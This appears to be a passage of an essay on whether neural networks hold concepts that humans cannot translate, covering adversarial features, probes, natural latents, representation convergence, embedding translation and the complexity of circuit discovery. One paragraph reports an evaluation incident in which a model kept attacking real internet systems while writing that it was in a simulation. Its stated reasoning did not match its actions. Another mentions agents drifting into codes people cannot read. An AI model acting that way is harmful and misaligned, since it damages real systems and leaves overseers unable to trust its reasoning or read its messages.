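In image recognition, the properties that classifiers use are themselves unfamiliar. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these errors arise because classifiers pick up real regularities that people cannot see. Many researchers had regarded the errors as glitches.

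A feature here is any number computed from an image. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, where x is an image and y its correct label. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but a tiny change to an image can make it indicate the wrong class.

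Ilyas and colleagues built two kinds of training set from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. For the first, they used a classifier already trained to resist adversarial changes. For each original picture, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated one until this classifier's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the original. They gave the new picture the original's label, which mostly only robust features still predicted. A new classifier, trained on these pictures in the ordinary way, got 85.4 per cent of normal test images right, and 48.2 per cent under a mild adversarial attack. A classifier trained on the original pictures got 95.3 per cent of normal test images right, but only 4.5 per cent under the same attack.

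The second construction kept only the features people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues made a small adversarial change to each picture so that a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the pictures look clear but wrongly labelled. Yet new classifiers trained on them did well on normal, correctly labelled test images. When the wrong class was chosen at random, they scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

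In a harder version, the pictures in each class were labelled as the next class, so that every dog, for example, was labelled a frog. A classifier that learned what people see in those pictures would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero. The trained classifier scored 43.7 per cent, so the invisible changes must have carried information about real frogs.

Critics soon showed that this was only part of the explanation. Goh found that some visible information leaks into the random version of the dataset. This leakage explains a little of the accuracy of classifiers trained on that version, but it cannot easily explain the results on the harder one. Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned how useful non-robust features are, since if they were useful, a network should be able to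 learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separated the examples that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of weights. The original experiments are still evidence that some predictive features are invisible to people, but not every adversarial example depends on them.

Non-robust features are the best candidates in this section for alien representations, but they do not meet the strict definition. People can understand features they cannot see, such as the ultraviolet markings on flowers. Nobody has given a comparable description of non-robust features, so people have not come to understand them, and whether they could remains an open question. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a model that relies on such features can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the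 model. That seems too strong, because an explanation could describe a pattern that people cannot see.

### Chess concepts at early and late layers

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) call the later layers of a chess-playing transformer "alien". The model has 18 layers and plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. The researchers trained probes to recognise six human concepts in its activations, including knight outposts, where pawns protect a knight deep in the opponent's position, and control of the centre. At layers 2 and 5 the probes were right about 70 to 85 per cent of the time. By layer 15 their accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

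The probes also did worse on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The most accurate type of probe recognised knight outposts in 83.6 per cent of ordinary positions, but in 72.4 per cent of Chess960 positions when trained on ordinary chess. Lomasov and colleagues infer that the model relies on memorised patterns and that its later layers move away from human thinking.

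The results show that these concepts become harder to read with these methods as the model gets closer to choosing a move, but the concepts may still be present. Two of the three types of probe read only the activation at the position of the proposed move, so the information could have moved elsewhere or taken a form that a simple probe misses. The third type reads every position, and its accuracy also falls, but it was the least accurate throughout, at 57 to 67 per cent on ordinary chess, so its decline is weaker evidence that the concepts disappear.

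High accuracy at the early layers is also ambiguous, because those layers are close to the description of the board and the probes may be picking up information that the model does not use to choose moves. Later layers may drop a concept that is no longer needed. The model plays Chess960 far worse than standard chess, and the new dataset has only 40 positions for each concept.

Above all, nobody has identified what replaces the human concepts. In the work on AlphaZero, researchers isolated particular concepts before asking whether people could learn them. Here the only evidence is a decline in probe accuracy, which would look much the same whether the replacement was an unfamiliar code, a concept people could learn or an alien one. Researchers therefore can't yet classify the case, and people still do not understand those layers.

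### Fractured and entangled representations

A network may also have no single representation of a concept, even when its outputs are perfect. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training often produces this result. They call a representation fractured if separate parts of the network handle the same concept in different contexts, and entangled if things that should vary independently affect one another. For example, an image generator's representation is entangled if changing a person's hair colour also changes the trees behind them.

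Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by converting the position of every pixel into a colour. This makes the network unusually easy to inspect, because each neuron's response to all possible inputs is also a picture. After one line of breeding produced a skull, they took that network's architecture, reset the weights to random values and trained it in the usual way to draw the same skull.

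The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but they differ internally. In the bred network, most neurons show symmetrical patterns, and changing a single weight can widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, the left and right sides match only in the final output, and changing a weight produces meaningless distortions.

The trained network may be just as orderly in some other set of coordinates. Kumar and colleagues tried an alternative set, and also changed many weights at once in random directions, but the disorder remained. A simple rotation is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a less obvious change of coordinates, like the one that made modular multiplication readable, could still reveal order.

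The comparison also puts the trained network at a disadvantage. It was trained on every pixel of a single picture, so nothing in its training rewarded it for representing symmetry, whereas the images from which the skull was bred were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on many skulls might develop one shared representation.

The evidence from large models is weaker. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both. In 2025, OpenAI's image generator could give a man an extra thumb but failed to do the same for an ape. These results come from a few prompts on old models, and such failures can have other causes.

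Studies of a transformer trained on the board game Othello give more direct evidence. The model keeps track of the board partly through very specific rules, such as one that applies only if someone has just played on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The game's actual rule is the same everywhere on the board.

Fracture does not seem inevitable, at least in small networks. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) add a second network to compress and reconstruct the first one's activations, and penalise the first network for the reconstruction error. A network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular neurons. On division modulo 97, the method cut the training needed for grokking to about a twelfth of that needed with the usual penalty on large weights alone. Regular representations therefore seem to help a network generalise, though people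 cannot necessarily read a pattern that another network can compress.

A fractured representation is closest to a familiar concept in an unfamiliar code, though it fits none of the three kinds exactly. Each Othello rule is easy to understand and involves only squares and pieces. People cannot find one pattern that stands for the general rule, because the network may not have one. A faithful translation would then be a list of special cases, which could be too long to keep in mind even if every line were clear.

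## Whether machine and human concepts converge

Networks may form concepts similar to people's without being told which ones to form, because they learn from the same world, often through text and pictures that people made. If they do, familiar concepts in unfamiliar codes should be common, and alien representations should be rare.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect machine and human concepts to converge. It holds that most of the detail in one part of the world makes no difference to distant parts, and that a small summary captures the detail that does. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone across the room needs to know little more about it than its temperature and pressure. Such summaries would help any learner that has to predict one part of the world from another. Very different learners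 should therefore arrive at roughly the same summaries, and these should include most everyday human concepts.

The way babies learn words gives the hypothesis some support. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must have picked out most of the candidate meanings before hearing the word. They then ask when two learners can be certain that one's concepts translate into the other's.

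### Natural latents

Alice and Bob each have a model of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two separate regions of a gas. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that the model uses but that nobody observes directly. Call these Λ_A and Λ_B. The result assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common:

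P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

This second condition is called mediation. Once Alice knows the temperature of the gas, for example, measuring one region tells her nothing more about the other. Alice's latent is natural if it also meets a condition called redundancy, which requires that either part alone is enough to work it out:

Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature passes, at least approximately, because thermometers in the two regions give the same reading. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ_A is natural, it is a function of Λ_B, whatever latent Bob uses. This holds because Bob's latent must capture all the information the two regions share, and that includes Alice's latent.

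They also prove that no weaker condition would suffice. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since both satisfy mediation. Alice's latent must therefore be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy requires.

Small errors in the conditions lead only to small errors in the translation. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with all values equally likely, and X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips. Bob's latent is the bias, and Alice's is the side that came up more often in the first batch. The same side nearly always comes up more often in the second batch, so seeing that batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent (a fair coin flip has 1 bit). The theorem then guarantees that knowing Bob's latent leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

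With one flip in each batch, no natural latent exists. The two flips are related through the bias, but neither is enough to work out anything they share. Many real quantities may be like this, with each observation giving only a little information about the common cause.

Trained networks could fail the other conditions too. A system that predicts the world better than people do makes different predictions from theirs, and such systems are the ones we would most expect to have new concepts. The guarantee also applies in only one direction. If a person, Alice, thinks in temperatures, she can be sure that a machine meeting the conditions has the information about temperature, but not that everything else in the machine's latent translates into her terms, unless that latent is natural too.

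Even the information about temperature may be hard to extract. If Bob memorises the position and speed of every molecule in X₁, Alice's temperature is a function of his latent, but he has no separate representation of it. The theorem doesn't limit how complicated that function can be. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners to represent natural latents explicitly, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation and so suits any system with limited capacity. But they offer this as an intuition, and experiments must test whether networks behave this way.

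### The Platonic hypothesis and its correction

Most of the experimental evidence comes from comparing one network with another. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

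Researchers can't compare two networks' activations number by number, because nothing ties the first number in one network to the first number in the other. They compare relations between inputs instead. Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 pictures through vision models and the pictures' captions through language models. For each picture i, let V(i) be the ten pictures with the closest activations, and L(i) the ten pictures whose captions have the closest activations in the language model. The score is the average over all pictures of

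|V(i) ∩ L(i)| / 10

A picture with three neighbours in common scores 0.3, and unrelated models would average about 0.01. Better language models scored higher both on this measure and on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a global measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks can get high similarity scores by chance. If two networks' activations are unrelated random numbers, CKA is still above zero, and it grows with d/n, where d is the number of values in an activation and n is the number of inputs. In these comparisons d/n went as high as 8. Depth can also raise the score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance,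 and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. More capable networks tend to be wider and deeper, so chance alone can make similarity appear to rise with capability.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, then repeated the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. If s is the real score and τ is the level that about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

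max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.30 becomes 0.14. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration cut the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models agree on which inputs are close together but not on how close.

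Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It still allows models to differ a lot. For example, two models could both put beagles next to terriers and trout next to salmon, yet disagree about whether dogs are more like fish or sofas. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges criteria for agreement in a lattice, with the Platonic claim at the top and the shared-neighbour evidence near the bottom. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations, and suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would need to consider what representations do in a task.

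The correction also weakens one piece of evidence for natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell cited the 2024 result as a sign that modern networks largely converge on common representations, but the corrected result supports only local agreement.

### Translating between machines without a dictionary

Some models summarise whole passages of text as lists of numbers called embeddings, mostly for use in search. If two such models arrange texts in similar ways, a researcher should be able to line up the arrangements and translate between the models without knowing which text produced which embedding. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called vec2vec.

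The researchers took a million embeddings from each of two models, M₁ and M₂, using different passages for each. An input adapter, A₁ or A₂, converts an embedding from its own model's format into a common one. A shared network T processes the result, and an output adapter, B₁ or B₂, converts it into the format of whichever model the researcher chooses. The translation of an embedding u from M₁ to M₂ is therefore

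F₁(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u)))

Since no passage appears in both sets, training has no correct translations to learn from. It relies on four requirements:

- Another network, which learns to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should be unable to do so. The same applies to embeddings from the two models in the common format.
- Converting an embedding into the common format and back should leave it unchanged.
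- Translating it into the other model's format and back should also leave it unchanged.
- Two passages should be as similar after translation as they were before.

The test was whether a translated embedding came closer to the correct target than to any of 8,191 others. Between models built on different base networks, translated embeddings passed this test 82 to 100 per cent of the time, and their average cosine with the target was between 0.74 and 0.87. Without translation, the cosines were around zero. Three of the models shared a base network, BERT, and their embeddings could nearly always be matched without translation, so success among those three is weak evidence for the method.

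The method is fragile. For one pair of models, removing either the round-trip requirement or the similarity requirement cut the success rate from 91 per cent to about zero. Translators trained on questions and answers based on Wikipedia did much worse on medical records, where success rates between models with different base networks ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. With CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, success rates ranged from 0 to 72 per cent.

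Vec2vec worked best between text models trained for much the same purpose, whereas Gröger and colleagues compared vision models with language models. This difference may explain why vec2vec can rely on the overall arrangement of the embeddings even though they found that global similarity does not grow. Vec2vec's poor results with CLIP are consistent with this explanation.

Vec2vec outputs a list of numbers, so Jha and colleagues used tools that work on M₂ to get words, such as one that turns its embeddings back into rough text. For some pairs of models, the text recovered from translated embeddings revealed something about the original in up to 80 per cent of emails, according to a judge model. This makes vec2vec a practical way to read familiar concepts in an unfamiliar model's embeddings, and a serious privacy risk. But if M₁ represented a concept that people have no word for, vec2vec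 might translate it perfectly and it would be just as unreadable in M₂.

### Matching messages by the beliefs they cause

Translating an unknown code into human language requires something that both sides share. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) used the speaker's situation. The networks it studied had learned to cooperate by sending each other lists of 64 numbers. In one game, two networks each steered a car through a crossing without being able to see the other. People played the same game, sending their messages in English.

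On this approach, a network's message z and an English phrase z′ mean the same if they give a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Let x_a be what the speaker observes and x_b what the listener observes. Records of who said what, and when, give the probabilities p(x_a | z, x_b) through Bayes' rule. The translator then picks the phrase with the lowest value of

q(z, z′) = E[ D_KL( p(x_a | z, x_b) ‖ p(x_a | z′, x_b) ) ]

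where E is an average over situations and D_KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose a message makes it 90 per cent likely that the other car is at the crossing. If "I'm here" makes this 85 per cent likely and "turning left" makes it 50 per cent likely, the translator chooses "I'm here".

A translation that gives the right belief can still lead to the wrong action. Andreas and colleagues imagine a game in which the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match a shape. The speaker's language has a word for hexagon, but the listener's has only "few" and "many" for the number of sides. "Many" is the accurate translation, but the hexagon is large, and only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever. They chose accuracy because they wanted people to form true beliefs about the system, and they proved that this choice still limits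 the loss in reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and q is at most D, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) on average, which is 0.1 when D is 0.005.

The results were modest even for their time. In the driving game, a simulated human listener had to identify which of two situations the speaker was in. It was right 57 per cent of the time with translated messages, 50 per cent with random phrases and 77 per cent with messages from people.

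The translator always returns a phrase that people used in the game, even when none fits. A high q for the best phrase would show that the fit is poor, but not why, since people might have the concept without having mentioned it while playing.

UniReps' *Neural Babel*, a later and smaller project, illustrates that a failed translation proves little. Two networks used 12 numbers to communicate which objects in a set to select. The selection rules were all simple, such as "red and circle", and the listener was right 99.6 per cent of the time. A third network, the translator, was trained on over a million examples labelled with the correct rule, but it recovered the exact rule only 38 per cent of the time. About 39 per cent of its answers were not valid rules, and 71 per cent of the valid ones selected the right objects. The errors came largely from how the translator composed its answers.

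### Comparing models with people

Studies that directly compare machine concepts with people's give mixed results. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They grouped the items by their embeddings in more than 40 language models and compared the groups with people's categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models reached about 0.55 at their best layers. Word2Vec and GloVe, much older methods that learn from which words occur together, did about as well. This suggests broad human categories are easy to learn from human text.

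The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but in most models the similarity between an item and its category name correlated below 0.2 with people's typicality ratings. A model might store typicality in some other way.

Shani and colleagues also scored each set of groups with

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group)

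where I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is, and β sets the balance between the two terms. Lower scores mean more efficient groups. The models' groups always scored lower than people's categories, and the paper concludes that models favour compression while people keep richer, less efficient concepts. However, the procedure that formed the models' groups, k-means, works by minimising the same squared distances that the score counts. People's categories had no such advantage, so the weak match on typicality is better evidence of a real difference.

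For images, researchers often use an odd-one-out test, in which a person or a model sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that a model's size and architecture had almost no effect on how often it agreed with people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. This is evidence against the idea that models become more human-like just by getting larger.

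*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) examined where models and humans disagree. Some of its triplets mixed very different things, some contained three things of the same kind, and some had two pictures from one class and one from another. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which models matched the majority human choice. Guessing would score 33.

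| Type of triplet | Original models | After training on human-like judgments | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Things of the same kind | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Two from one class, one from another | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

The original models could often tell classes apart as well as people can, but most were poor at judging how very different things relate. One put lizards close to some plants and fruits because the images had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained a teacher model on human judgments, used it to label many more image triplets, and fine-tuned the other models on those labels, which closed most of the gap with people. The models also became more like one another, and in 32 of 40 tests they got better at recognising a class from a single example. Networks can evidently organise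 concepts much as people do, but ordinary training does not reliably produce this.

A model can also make the same choices as people for different reasons. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices with 20 million from VGG-16, an older image classifier. From each set, it derived about 70 dimensions, such as "animal" or "round", that predict the choices. Human and network similarities correlated at 0.55. People relied mainly on what things are, while the network relied more on how they look. A sizeable share of their matching choices came from different dimensions.

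The network's dimensions looked convincing on their own. Heat maps highlighted sensible parts of each picture, and images generated to maximise a dimension fitted its label. Only comparison with the human data showed that the "animal" dimension was very low for some animals and high for things such as cages and mesh.

### Why agreement between machines is not enough

Two models can be similar to each other even if only one of them is similar to people. For example, if the two models' similarity judgments correlate at 0.7, and one model's judgments correlate at 0.7 with people's, the other model's judgments could still have zero correlation with people's.

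Most large models have similar architectures, learn from overlapping data and train on similar tasks, so they may agree with each other because of how engineers build them. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues showed that models can agree on features that people cannot see. Pierucci and colleagues note that two models could converge on a distinction that people cannot yet describe adequately.

There is evidence on the other side, at least for vision. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions in varied networks and found some that recur across architectures and tasks, including ones that reflect the meaning of a picture. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 models and found that those with more of these shared dimensions were better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of macaques, with a correlation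 of 0.74. Engineers' choices are unlikely to explain a resemblance between networks and macaques, so part of what the networks share probably comes from the visual world. But predicting brain activity well shows only that the information is present, much as a probe does, and activity in a macaque's visual cortex is not the same thing as a human concept.

The test material limits all of these comparisons with people. The image studies by Mahner and colleagues and Muttenthaler and colleagues rely on human judgments of 1,854 named objects, and Shani and colleagues used words from familiar categories. If a model made a distinction that cuts across these objects and categories, it would at most lower the model's score slightly, and nobody could tell from the score what the distinction was.

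## Whether some representations have no human translation

Pierucci and colleagues ask whether language models contain distinctions that have no adequate counterpart among human concepts. They write M for all the distinctions that a given model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. What remains is

X = M \ H

that is, everything in M that is not in H. They call the members of X xeno-representations, after the Greek word for a stranger.

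X depends on the concepts people have now, so it is not quite the set of alien representations in the strict sense. If the model were AlphaZero, the concepts that grandmasters learned from it would have been in X before the lessons and in H afterwards. X could therefore have many members even if people could learn all of them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) reserve the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that would remain incomprehensible to people.

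### Searching with human labels

Nearly everything researchers have identified inside language models is familiar, from place names to refusal. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations in such a large universe. Networks could organise information in a vast number of ways, yet the ones people find look ordinary.

People who think some representations have no human translation argue that researchers mostly search for familiar concepts. A probe needs labelled examples. Network Dissection, a method for image models, compares each unit with a fixed vocabulary of objects, textures and colours. Work on persona vectors starts from a verbal description of a character trait and builds contrasting cases that bring it out. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but researchers usually judge them by whether someone can label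 their features afterwards. The successes of these methods therefore don't show what else models contain.

This describes the methods fairly, but some searches start from the model's own parts. Cammarata's audits examined neurons without preselecting them and left few not yet understood, and Tigges and colleagues could largely replace a neuron's activations with predictions from a written description. The remaining prediction error could come from poor descriptions, the judge model's mistakes, or something that no description would capture, and nobody has separated these causes. These results make it hard to believe that most of what neurons do is beyond description. A small but important part could still go unnoticed, especially if raters accept a loose label such as "expectation violation" for something more exact.

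Pierucci and colleagues also point to networks that learn from signals people have few words for. One network arranges odour molecules on a map that preserves how they smell to people, and the same map predicts responses in distantly related animals. An electronic nose is a more extreme example, since it registers smells as the combined response of an array of gas sensors. People can evidently map and use a representation before they can describe it, but this does not show that they could never describe it. People recognise many smells they cannot name, and a chemist can explain what a gas sensor responds to.

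### Counting properties and descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are more possible properties than descriptions. Let Z be the set of all possible activations at one layer and position, treated as lists of numbers with unlimited precision. A property is any subset of Z. For example, the property of containing "spider" is the set of activations that contain "spider". A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code.

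Someone could list all possible descriptions, starting with the shortest, so there are no more of them than there are whole numbers. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that there are more properties than that. Let P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on be the properties that the descriptions pick out, and choose a different activation z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on for each. Now define a new property D by the rule

zₙ is in D exactly when zₙ is not in Pₙ

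D differs from P₁ on z₁, from P₂ on z₂, and so on down the list, so no description on the list specifies D.

The proof is sound, but it has little to do with networks. It works as well for an ideal thermometer that can show any temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and a thermometer has no concepts. Nearly all the properties in its count are arbitrary collections that no mechanism responds to. Pierucci and colleagues accept this.

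Every property that a network could use has a finite description. A trained network is a finite list of weights, so anyone can specify a distinction it computes by giving the weights, the layer and a rule such as "the amount of direction v is above 2". A language could also express D if someone added a word for it, but the enlarged language would then be unable to express some other property.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, which makes Z finite. If Z has N members, there are 2ᴺ properties, and listing the activations that have a property describes it completely. Pierucci and colleagues concede that the gap is then one of length and complexity. The descriptions can still be enormously long. An activation of ten numbers, each either on or off, has 1,024 possible states and about 10³⁰⁸ properties. Descriptions of up to 100 bits, or about a dozen letters, can pick out at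 most 2.5 × 10³⁰ of them. Most of the others have no description much shorter than a full list.

The distinctions that a trained network computes are far simpler than a typical property of its activations. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so describing a typical property would take about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ bits, a number with almost 20,000 digits. The model's 8 billion weights determine every distinction it computes, and they take up 16 gigabytes.

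A translation has to be something a person can follow, which those 16 gigabytes are not. Printed with one character per byte and 2,000 characters per page, the weights would fill 8 million pages. Shortening them would not be enough, because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They argue that the best explanation also depends on which concepts the reader already has. Nobody understood the weights of the network that learned modular addition until researchers recognised rotation in them. A few lines of trigonometry then accounted for nearly all of the network's output. Whether every representation has a short description that people can understand is an empirical question that counting cannot settle.

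Pierucci and colleagues make a related argument from geometry. If z_A is a model's representation of love and z_B its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, then

z(α) = (1 − α)z_A + αz_B

gives a point halfway between them when α is 0.5, although people have no concept for what lies there. They agree that the existence of this point is not interesting in itself. If later layers simply respond to half of each ingredient, then "half love, half Gödel" is a complete translation, however odd. The point needs a new concept only if the model treats it in a way that nobody could predict from the two ingredients.

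### Identifying a representation without interpreting it

To look for real cases, Pierucci and colleagues separate identifying a representation, which means locating it and changing it with stable effects, from interpreting it, which means saying what distinction it draws. They propose three criteria for a candidate xeno-representation:

- Researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly across a defined set of contexts.
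- Intervening on it changes the model's later computation or behaviour.
- The available methods of interpretation give a weak or unstable account of it, while the structure itself stays stable.

A candidate for a representation with no human translation becomes stronger if independent methods find a related structure but people keep labeling it differently. Pierucci and colleagues also want researchers to find candidates in one dataset and test them on another, because a search through enough structures and effects will turn up striking coincidences.

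These are reasonable rules for deciding what to study, but the third criterion measures whether today's methods fail, and they can fail for several reasons. Networks trained on modular multiplication would probably have met all three criteria until *The Discrete-Log Clock* put the numbers in a better order, even though the concept was already familiar.

A structure can also affect behaviour without representing anything. If a direction controlled only the overall size of the activations, changing it would have reliable effects, but no label would fit because the direction would not represent anything. The criteria do not exclude such cases.

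Nobody has confirmed a xeno-representation, let alone one that is alien in the strict sense. Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples. In one, a model treats several apparently unrelated internal states as interchangeable, and researchers can swap them but cannot say what they have in common. Another, the "echoid", makes distant words more likely to share some feature of spelling. Pierucci and colleagues admit that people could describe the echoid completely, so it does not meet their own definition.

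Pierucci and colleagues also discuss a real incident from cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic investigated in 2026. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was working in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Making it clearer to the model that the internet was real did not reliably stop its attacks. They say explicitly that the incident is not evidence of a xeno-representation. The model's written reasoning was a poor guide to what drove its actions, but the distinction between real and simulated is an ordinary one.

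They expect xeno-representations to be more likely in models trained to cooperate. In experiments they cite, agents trained together reached near-perfect scores using codes that people could hardly interpret. Other agents started with human language and drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at the task. Such training rewards a message for its effect on another model, whether or not a person can read it. This could plausibly produce strange codes, but those codes may carry familiar content. In the UniReps game, the networks exchanged rules as simple as "red and circle".

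### The cost of finding an explanation

A network may have a short, clear explanation that nobody can find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, study how hard it is to find one in multi-layer perceptrons, networks where every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. A circuit is any subset of the neurons, with the connections between them. It is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. The task is to determine whether the network has a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons.

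Checking one circuit is easy, because a computer only has to run it. But a network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible circuits, or about 10³⁰. To show that no general shortcut is likely, Adolfi and colleagues use a problem about cliques. A clique in a group of people is a subset in which everyone knows everyone else, and computer scientists know of no fast general way to find large ones. Adolfi and colleagues turn any such group into a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that the group contains a clique of k people exactly when the network has a sufficient circuit of

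k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2

neurons. For example, five people with six acquaintances among them give a network of 13 neurons. It has a sufficient circuit of 8 neurons exactly when some three of the people all know one another. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore find cliques fast as well. That would prove P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

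*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extends the analysis to many other questions, some of which are easy.

| What the researcher wants | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Neurons that respond strongly to every input in one set and weakly to every input in another | Quick |
| A sufficient circuit for one input, with at least one neuron known to be essential to it | Quick |
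| The smallest sufficient circuit for one input | No quick method unless P = NP |
| The smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output for one input | No quick method unless P = NP |
| The smallest circuit that is sufficient for all possible inputs | Probably harder still |

The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit can be at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest. The search in the second row of the table is quick because a researcher can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. That neuron is essential to the remaining circuit, but many of the others may be superfluous. The search in the first row is quick only because the researcher supplies the two sets of inputs, and Pierucci and colleagues say this kind of search is biased towards familiar concepts.

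The last row helps explain why some circuits look faithful in tests but fail elsewhere. A circuit that matches the network on every tested input may not match it on others, and checking every possible input is much harder.

A recent result in theoretical computer science leaves most of this intact. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n true-or-false variables, takes time that grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some c above zero. Some hardness results for cliques depended on the hypothesis and are no longer established. Adolfi and colleagues instead assume that P and NP differ and, for claims such as the one about shallow networks, a related conjecture called FPT ≠ W[1]. Both assumptions remain open, although the refutation removes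 one argument for the conjecture. The refutation makes no practical difference yet. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

The hardness results concern the worst case, and the proof uses networks designed to hide a clique. Trained networks may be easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The ranking method Arora and colleagues used finds small circuits but doesn't guarantee that they are the smallest.

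How hard a search is also has little to do with whether a translation exists. An explanation can be hard to find but easy to understand once someone points it out, as the clique is. Researchers still have to interpret a circuit even when it is small.

### When several explanations fit

Sometimes a search finds more than one good explanation. Suppose neurons A and B do the same job and the network needs only one of them. Then A alone and B alone are equally good circuits, and a researcher who reports only A has missed the circuit consisting of B.

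Even a single circuit can have several readings. A neuron that is on exactly when both of its inputs are on computes "and" if "on" means true. If "on" means false, it computes "or", because its output is then true unless both inputs are false. Nothing in the neuron settles which reading is right. The rest of the network may settle it by fixing what the inputs and output stand for, but researchers often have to interpret those too.

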